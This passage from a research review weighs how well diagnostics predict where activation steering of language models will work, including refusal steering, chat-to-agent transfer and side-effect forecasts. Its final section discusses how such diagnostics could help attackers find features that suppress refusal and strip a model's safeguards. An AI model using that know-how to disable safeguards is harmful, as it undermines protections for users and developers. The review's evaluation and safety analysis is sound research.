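Cases where the score and the effect are both close to zero need separate treatment. Suppose ten concepts have a score of zero and don't respond to steering, while another ten have positive scores and effects that are unrelated to each other. The rank correlation across all 20 would still be 0.86, which happens to be the correlation Billa found on three models. The diagnostic in this example can rule out concepts that won't respond to steering, but it can't help researchers choose among the others. They should therefore report the correlation both with and without the near-zero cases, as Billa does.

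### How precise is the correlation?

A standard approximation gives the uncertainty in a correlation ρ from n independent cases:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

Khan and colleagues' strongest result was a correlation of ρ = −0.546 with n = 73. This gives z = −0.613 with a standard error of 1/√70 ≈ 0.120. The 95% interval for z is −0.613 ± 1.96 × 0.120, or −0.847 to −0.378. Converted back to correlations, the interval is −0.69 to −0.36, so the true relationship could be strong or fairly modest. Since this was the largest of many correlations in the study, it is more likely to overestimate the true relationship than to underestimate it.

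The nearest-neighbour result for Llama at layer 23 (ρ = −0.163, n = 300) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, with an interval of about −0.27 to −0.05 and a p-value of 0.0046. But ρ² is only 0.027, so the two rankings share less than 3% of their variance. If both quantities followed bell curves, the more crowded of two random features would be easier to steer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For ρ = −0.546, the figure would be about 69%.

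The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but Bhattarai and Alhanai measured many layers for each of their 38 datasets, and layers measured on the same dataset aren't independent. If each dataset counted only once, the interval for their SNR correlation of 0.77 on Qwen 3 14B would be about 0.60 to 0.87. This is still good evidence of a relationship, but the interval is too wide to show that one separation measure is slightly better than another.

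Comparisons between correlations are even less certain. Khan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more orderly features, because the correlation at layer 20 was −0.288 on Gemma-2-2B and −0.546 on Gemma-2-9B. The difference between the two z values is 0.316, with a standard error of 0.161, which is barely significant by the usual standard. Layer 20 is also 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one, which could explain the difference equally well.

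### Simple baselines and controls

A diagnostic can forecast well and still add almost nothing to what a researcher already knows. Suppose it and a simple baseline each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The diagnostic's correlation after controlling for the baseline is

(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 0.13

The best baseline depends on the forecast. For Billa's diagnostic it would be the unsteered model's accuracy, and for a forecast of fine-tuning's effects it would be the average drift that Hunter and colleagues measured.

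A test of a diagnostic should control for layer depth, because many properties of a model change with depth. For example, three early layers might have diagnostic scores of 1, 2 and 3 and steering effects of 3, 2 and 1, while three late layers have scores of 11, 12 and 13 and effects of 13, 12 and 11. The overall correlation would be 0.95, but within each group the layer with the highest score would have the smallest steering effect.

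A measure can pass a shuffling test just because it rises with depth. Billa randomly reassigned steering effects to layers within each family 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as strong as the real one. But shuffling also destroys the smooth rise in the effect towards the late layers, so any measure that rises late would probably pass. Billa acknowledges that the test doesn't account for the similarity of neighbouring layers, and relies on the straight-line control for depth instead. With that control, the correlation was 0.65 to 0.87 for four of the five original families but only 0.37 for geography.

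Intervention strength needs a similar control, because a diagnostic that appears to predict a vector's effect may only be tracking the vector's length. The fairest way to compare side effects is to choose coefficients that produce the same change in the target behaviour.

### New cases, calibrated forecasts and better decisions

A predictor can learn facts about particular concepts that don't help with others, so researchers should test it on new concepts, as Fan and colleagues did, and on new models. Billa proposes predicting negligible steering when the highest A_lin is below 0.05 and likely success when it is above 0.1. Billa set these cutoffs using three models and checked them on two others, but with the same concepts. A harder test would use new concepts as well as new models.

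Someone deciding whether to steer also needs calibrated forecasts, meaning that about 70% of the attempts with a predicted 70% chance of success should succeed. Suppose a predictor gives one group of features a 90% chance and another an 80% chance, when the true rates are 30% and 10%. It ranks the groups correctly, but a researcher expecting to need about one attempt in the better group would need more than three on average. Ranking measures such as AUROC can't detect this miscalibration. Neither can the macro-F1 score that Fan and colleagues use, because it depends only on which label the predictor chooses.

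Calibration can also fail when a diagnostic is applied to a new set of features. Suppose a test correctly classifies 80% of features that steer and 80% of those that don't. If half of all features steer, 80% of its positive predictions will be right. If only 10% steer, it will flag 8 features that steer and 18 that don't out of every 100, so only 31% of its positive predictions will be right. The same drop could occur when a diagnostic is tested on a filtered set, where most features responded to steering, and then used on an unfiltered one.

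The most useful evidence for a diagnostic is that it improves decisions on data not used to build it. If researchers chose the best of several selection rules using the test data, even a useless rule would look good. For example, if 20 useless rules had independent scores with a standard error of 0.02, the best would beat the true average by about 0.037 through luck alone. Duan's test on held-out features and new passages avoided this problem. A selection rule should also beat what researchers would otherwise do, such as trying the most active features.

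### Prognostic and predictive markers

Doctors face a similar problem when a measurement seems to predict how well a treatment works. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) distinguishes prognostic markers from predictive ones, though some markers are both. A prognostic marker indicates how a patient is likely to fare, for example whether a disease will return. Patients with a predictive marker are more likely than similar patients without it to benefit from a treatment or be harmed by it.

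In general, researchers can't separate the two by studying only treated patients. If patients with a marker live longer on a new drug, the drug may help them more, or they may have lived longer anyway. The same ambiguity arises with steering. Here is an invented example in which a diagnostic gives some concepts a high score and others a low one:

| Diagnostic score | Behaviour appears without steering | Behaviour appears with steering | Effect of steering |
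|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Low | 10% | 40% | +30 points |

Steering has three times as much effect on concepts with low diagnostic scores as on those with high scores. A researcher who looked only at steered answers would miss this and conclude that the diagnostic identifies concepts that steer well. The diagnostic is a good prognostic marker, but it is misleading as a predictive marker of how much effect steering will have.

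A measurement of how strongly a model already shows a behaviour could appear to predict the effect of steering while mostly describing the unsteered model. In Nadaf's experiments with function vectors, the logit lens predicted accuracy after steering much better than it predicted the improvement from steering. Braun also describes a finding from earlier work that steering vectors generalise best when the model already shows the target behaviour without them.

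Researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can run the same prompt with and without steering. Khan and colleagues subtract the unsteered refusal rate, and Fan and colleagues exclude cases that already succeed without steering. A second comparison, with random directions of the same length, works like a placebo. If random directions change the behaviour almost as much, the diagnostic may be predicting how easily the model is disturbed rather than the effect of the chosen direction.

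Even a true predictive marker may not change the decision about whether to intervene. If steering raises success by 30 points for one group and 15 for another, a researcher would probably steer both. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls this a quantitative interaction. A qualitative interaction, in which treatment helps one group but has no effect on the other or harms it, is more useful for choosing a treatment. So a diagnostic that identifies the prompts where a steering vector lowers success could be more valuable than one that ranks the prompts where it raises success.

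Medical trials sometimes exclude patients whom a diagnostic predicts won't respond. The definitive trials of vemurafenib, a melanoma drug, enrolled only patients with a particular BRAF mutation, because compelling early evidence suggested it wouldn't work in others. A similar shortcut would be risky for language model interventions, even given Billa's rule that difference-of-means steering fails when A_lin is near zero. Function vectors often worked where the logit lens failed, and researchers would have missed this if they had tested only cases where the lens succeeded.

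### Forecasts outside the original setting

Researchers usually choose steering coefficients by testing single chat prompts, but developers may want to use them in agents, which work over many steps and call tools. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Lucas Pinto measured how refusal changed with the coefficient in both settings. An earlier paper by Pinto had summarised the transfer as a gain, measured at one coefficient:

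T = effect of steering in the agent / effect of steering in chat

A single measurement of T, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat, can't distinguish a change in potency from a change in efficacy. Suppose an intervention of strength α has an effect of 80α / (α + 10) percentage points in chat, so the effect approaches 80 points as α grows and reaches half of that at α = 10. If the effect at α = 10 is 40 points in chat and 20 in the agent, T = 0.5. Efficacy may have fallen, with the maximum effect halved to 40 points, or potency may have fallen, with the maximum still at 80 but α = 30 needed to reach half of it. At α = 90, the effect in chat is 72 points, and the effect in the agent would be 36 if efficacy had fallen (T = 0.5) or 60 if potency had fallen (T ≈ 0.83). A stronger intervention would therefore recover most of the effect only if potency had changed.

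Pinto fitted a curve in each setting and compared the curves' midpoints, the coefficients that gave half the full effect. Six of the eight combinations of model and steering goal passed the study's checks. The gain analysis covers only the first five rows because Pinto set its scope before adding Gemma.

| Model and goal | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Range of T across coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
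| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | not computed |

In all five cases with a gain, steering looked stronger in the agent at some coefficients and weaker at others. Llama at α = 9 and Qwen2.5-7B at α = 53 had nearly the same gain (1.00 and 1.04), although Llama needed a larger coefficient in the agent and Qwen a smaller one.

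The evidence that the midpoint can move in either direction is weaker than the evidence against the gain. Only Llama's midpoint moved up, and the interval for that shift includes zero under a stricter rule that drops the highest coefficients. The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same height in both settings, but Pinto doesn't conclude that the maximum useful effect was the same. When steering reduces refusal, for example, both curves can reach zero.

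In one of the two excluded cases, incoherent answers made the estimate misleading. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal, the measured effect in the agent fell from 0.995 at α = 30 to about zero at α = 43 as the answers became incoherent. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37.1, a coefficient Pinto hadn't tested, and implied that the agent needed a push about 20 units larger than chat did. But the point where the measured effect crossed one half implied that the agent needed a push 3.6 units smaller than chat did.

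Pinto also tried to predict how far the midpoint would move. The predictor used the model's sensitivity to steering in the two settings and ranked four, then five, cases perfectly. Before collecting the full data for Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a prediction that Gemma's midpoint would be higher in the agent and that its shift, adjusted for scale, would rank first of six. Instead, the midpoint fell by 38%. Chance alone would rank four cases perfectly once in 24 tries and five cases once in 120, so a perfect ranking isn't very surprising if a researcher has considered many possible predictors.

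A cross-validated comparison was also misleading. Pinto fitted predictors on three of four model families, tested them on the fourth, and repeated this for each family. Pinto's predictor explained 99.9% of the variation, yet it got even the direction of the shift wrong on Gemma. Billa's A_lin had a mean error of 68.8, compared with 9.4 for guessing the average shift. This doesn't refute the original diagnostic, because Billa never claimed that A_lin could predict this shift, but it shows that a diagnostic that works in one setting may fail in another.

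A diagnostic that forecasts a coefficient of 17 for Qwen2.5-7B could be exactly right for reducing refusal in chat and nearly three times too high in an agent. A simple correction for the length of the residual stream wouldn't fix this. Llama needed a larger coefficient in the agent, even though the stream was 9% to 14% shorter there in all five cases that Pinto measured, and a shorter stream suggests that a smaller coefficient should suffice. A diagnostic might still rank features correctly in both settings, which researchers could test by measuring α* for the same features in each.

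### How the main studies compare

None of the six main studies below tested its diagnostic on a 2026 frontier model. Billa cites Anthropic's work on 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that linear directions had causal effects on behaviour. As Billa describes it, this is evidence that steering works in a much more capable model, not that a measurement can predict where it will work.

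In the table, "partly" means that a study met the standard for only some of its results or against only some of the obvious alternatives. "n/a" means that the test doesn't clearly apply to the design.

| Test | Khan and colleagues | Duan | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Billa | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable outcome | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
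| Cases not selected by outcome | no | yes | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Simple baselines | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Control for depth | yes | n/a | yes | partly | n/a | n/a |
| Control for strength or effect size | no | partly | no | no | yes | n/a |
| Result without trivial zeros | yes | n/a | no | yes | n/a | n/a |
| What was new in the test | features | features, passages | questions | models | prompts, concepts | training data |
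| Calibrated forecasts | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Better decision on fresh data | no | partly | no | partly | yes | no |

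## When is a diagnostic worth running instead of simply testing the intervention?

Even an accurate diagnostic is worth running only if it improves on trying the intervention. This is most likely when there are many candidate interventions, each full test takes a lot of work, or a failed trial is hard to undo. Steering a small model on a few prompts meets none of these conditions. Fine-tuning is slower to test, and if the altered model is an agent that sends messages or deletes files, a trial can have permanent effects. A diagnostic might also reveal side effects that an ordinary test wouldn't measure, or show why a method failed.

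### How many tests does a screen save?

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 features, of which 200 steer cleanly. Testing them in random order takes 5 full tests per clean feature on average. Now suppose a screen passes 70% of the clean features (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of the others (its specificity). It passes 140 clean features and 240 others, so the researcher needs only 380 / 140 ≈ 2.7 full tests per clean feature, but misses the 60 clean features that the screen rejects.

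Current diagnostics achieve roughly this accuracy. It corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77 if the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, and Khan and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.82 with decoder geometry. An AUROC of 0.61 would mean about 3.9 tests per clean feature, and 0.82 would mean about 2.4. However, Khan and colleagues were predicting which features need small coefficients, not which ones steer cleanly.

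The screen also takes some work. Let p be the share of features that are clean, s the sensitivity, t the specificity, and c the cost of screening one feature as a fraction of a full test. Then

cost per clean feature = (c + ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)) / (ps)

Without the screen, the cost is 1/p. The screen is therefore cheaper only if

c < (1 − p)(s + t − 1)

The table shows the cost per clean feature, in full tests, when s and t are both 70%.

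| Share of features that are clean | No screen | Free screen | Screen costing 10% of a full test | Highest cost at which the screen pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 22 | 29.1 | 39% |
| 10% | 10 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 36% |
| 20% | 5 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 4% |

Decoder crowding takes almost no compute to measure once someone has trained the SAE. Steering at one of the eight strengths that Khan and colleagues tested would take 12.5% of the compute of their full sweep, so a trial with this accuracy would save compute in every row except the last. But a screen can't help if nearly every candidate works. In their experiments on Llama, all 300 features reached the refusal threshold, so there were no failures to avoid. In Fan and colleagues' dataset, only 11% to 23% of individual attempts succeeded.

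Some screens also need training data, such as the results for 300 features per model that Duan used. If 20% of features were clean, testing 300 would reveal about 60 clean ones, so someone who wanted only ten would not need the screen. Someone who wanted as many as possible could test 300 of the 1,000 features and screen the other 700. The screen would pass 266, and testing those would reveal 98 more clean features. The total would be 158 clean features from 566 tests, or 3.6 tests per clean feature.

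Drug developers face the same trade-off between the accuracy of a screen and the number of candidates they can put through it. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled drug discovery as a series of screens, each of which changes the odds that a candidate is good:

odds after = odds before × s / (1 − t)

In the example, the odds that a feature is clean rise from 200:800 to 140:240. "When Quality Beats Quantity", a paper on drug discovery, found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between a screen and the final outcome by 0.1 can matter as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. This is a reason to prefer a brief trial to a less predictive calculation on the weights, even if the trial takes longer. The advantage would be smaller for steering if about a fifth of features are clean, because successful drugs are much rarer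 than that.

### Lost candidates and misleading scores

Losing 60 clean features doesn't matter if the other 140 are good substitutes, but it matters a lot if only one feature in the dictionary matches the concept someone wants to steer. It is therefore better to use the score to decide which features to test first than to discard any. If the first 380 don't include what the researcher needs, they can go on to test the other 620, about one in ten of which is clean.

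A screen built for one model can be worse than no screen on another, as crowding would have been on Qwen3-8B. A screen with 40% sensitivity and 40% specificity would pass 80 clean features and 480 others, raising the number of tests per clean feature from 5 to 7, so it wouldn't be worth running even if it took no time or compute.

Researchers can reduce this risk by first testing a random sample of features on the new model. With 50 features, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.15, so researchers can usually tell a correlation of −0.5 from zero, but not one of −0.2. The sample has to include features with low scores, or researchers can't check whether the screen rejects the right ones.

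Another objection is that choosing only the highest scores may weaken the relationship that made the score useful. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the case

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the real goal, and ξ is an error that is independent of G. The result depends on how common extreme errors are.

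If G and ξ are both normally distributed, a stricter cutoff on M still selects candidates with higher G on average. Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.5. The top 10% of candidates by M average 0.88 standard deviations above the mean on G, and the top 1% average 1.33. Within the top 10%, the correlation is only about 0.23, so M is much worse at ranking the candidates that pass than at ranking the full set.

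Extreme errors can reverse this. Suppose 1% of features score very high because of a flaw in the dictionary but are only average at steering, while the correlation between score and steering performance among the rest is 0.5. The top 10% would still average about 0.81 standard deviations above the mean, but the top 1% would consist entirely of flawed features and be no better than a random choice. Something similar happened in Guo and colleagues' experiments with the features with the largest probe slopes.

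El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when extreme errors are common enough, the measure M and the goal G can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They found that this doesn't change the nature of the effect when extreme values of the error and the goal are both rare, but they gave an example with frequent extreme errors in which optimising too hard does harm. Researchers can't tell from an overall correlation which case applies to a steering diagnostic, but they can check by testing some features from the diagnostic's top 1%, top 10% and top half, and comparing how well they steer.

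### Costs that a narrow test misses

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Performance Gap* how much capability a model can lose when steering seems to work. They studied Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description of a behaviour and generates examples with and without it. The tool then finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets and chooses an activation for each feature. They used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, while the models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Another language model graded the answers out of 5 for behaviour and coherence.

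| Method | Behaviour, 8B / 70B | Coherence, 8B / 70B | Accuracy, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for the behaviour | 2.78 / 3.09 | 4.6 / 4.9 | 64.1% / 85.5% |
| Asking for it in the prompt | 2.98 / 3.11 | 4.6 / 4.9 | 66.2% / 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 / 3.57 | 2.2 / 3.9 | 46.3% / 73.4% |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 / 3.33 | 2.5 / 4.4 | 52.9% / 79.0% |

Someone who looked only at the behaviour score would choose Auto Steer over prompting, even though it lowered accuracy by 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. The loss varied widely between behaviours. On the smaller model, accuracy was 60.8% when steering towards conciseness but 24.7%, about the level of guessing, when steering towards an educational style. Answers without the required tag counted as wrong, so some of the loss may come from unfinished answers rather than lost knowledge.

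Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gave the best balance, but prompting barely changed the behaviour score on the larger model. They tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so a weaker intervention might have preserved more accuracy. Since they didn't compare different features for the same behaviour, it's unclear how much of the lost accuracy was due to the choice of features and how much to the strength.

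The study also supports testing capability more than it supports using a diagnostic. If the model answered 100 questions with steering and 100 without, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 7 points, so a short test would usually detect an 18-point drop. A diagnostic would be more useful for choosing among hundreds of features before that test, or for finding side effects that nobody thought to test.

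In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) graded steered answers from three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. Many of the changes were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4 across the whole range of usable coefficients.

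The effects of steering one trait on another were often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict this asymmetry. Similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict how much steering would affect refusal, so a low similarity is no reason to skip a safety test.

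Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only unsteered answers. They fitted a linear map W that predicts the activations four or five layers after the steering layer from those at the steering layer. They also trained a probe r to recognise each behaviour at the later layer. For a steering vector v,

predicted change = (Wv)·r

Among the largest 10% of predicted changes, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other steering vectors was better than the forecast at finding the largest side effects, but calculating it requires steering data.

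The forecast needed 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, while measuring the side effects of dozens of steering vectors took about 128,000 steered answers. At 96 prompts and 20 answers per prompt, testing one vector takes 1,920 answers, about as many as the forecast needs. The forecast therefore saves a lot of work for someone comparing many vectors, but almost none for someone testing only one.

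### Explaining a failure

A diagnostic can also help if it shows which method to try next. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which function vectors did better on tasks that require precision, while in-context vectors, another kind of steering vector, were better at shifting behaviour. If a feature detects a concept but has a low output score, raising its coefficient may only make the text incoherent, so a vector trained for steering would be a more sensible next step.

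A wrong explanation can lead researchers to abandon a method that works, as Billa's rules could have done with function vectors. To test an explanation, researchers need to try both the method it recommends and the one it rejects, and check whether the recommended one succeeds more often.

### Ordering candidates, choosing settings and approving interventions

A diagnostic needs the least accuracy when researchers use it only to rank candidate interventions for testing. If they test every intervention before adopting it, a bad ranking wastes time but doesn't lead them to adopt a bad intervention. A rank correlation of 0.3 can be enough if the score takes little work to compute and there are many candidates.

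Choosing settings requires accurate numbers as well as a good ranking. If a feature works only between α = 3 and α = 5, a forecast must fall within 25% of the midpoint, 4, to be usable. Forecasts from decoder crowding aren't that accurate. Forecasts can still shorten a search that ends in a real test, as they did in Robertson and colleagues' layer search and Fan and colleagues' coefficient search. The final test has to match the intended use, because *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* reports differences between chat and agents.

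A diagnostic has to meet a much higher standard if it is used to approve interventions without testing them. Suppose 5% of interventions have a serious side effect, and a diagnostic catches 70% of these and approves 70% of the rest. Out of 1,000 interventions, it would approve 680, of which 15 (2.2%) would be harmful. If both rates were 90%, about 0.6% of the approved interventions would be harmful. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are harmful would require fully testing about 300 approved interventions and finding no harmful ones. None of the main studies of steering diagnostics tested close to that many.

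A favourable indicator can mislead when it replaces a direct test of the outcome, as has happened in medicine. Regulators have approved drugs for improving a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes drugs that suppressed abnormal heart rhythms but turned out to increase mortality. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, trials that used surrogates as their main outcome overestimated the benefits of treatment by more than 40%.

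Doctors measure surrogate outcomes after treatment, so the closest parallel is a narrow test run after steering, such as the behaviour score for Auto Steer. A forecast made before the intervention is even less direct evidence. The best argument for diagnostics here is that they can add tests without replacing any. A developer could use Ong and colleagues' forecast to decide which of 67 behaviours to check first, and would still run the standard capability and safety tests if the forecast was favourable.

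### Misuse

A diagnostic that finds easily steered features could also help someone remove a model's safeguards. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, particularly for suppressing refusal, and plan to release their code only after a safety review. They tested only steering towards more refusal, so it's unknown whether crowding also predicts which features suppress it.

Ong and colleagues reply that steering already requires access to a model's internals, so their forecast adds little to what an attacker can do. This is a good reply for small open models, where an attacker can try many features. It is weaker when each trial takes a lot of work, because a diagnostic would save an attacker as much work as it saves anyone else. An attacker also needs only one feature that works, so it matters little if the screen misses other good candidates. A developer checking for weaknesses can use the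 scores to decide which features to test first, but would still have to test the low-scoring ones.
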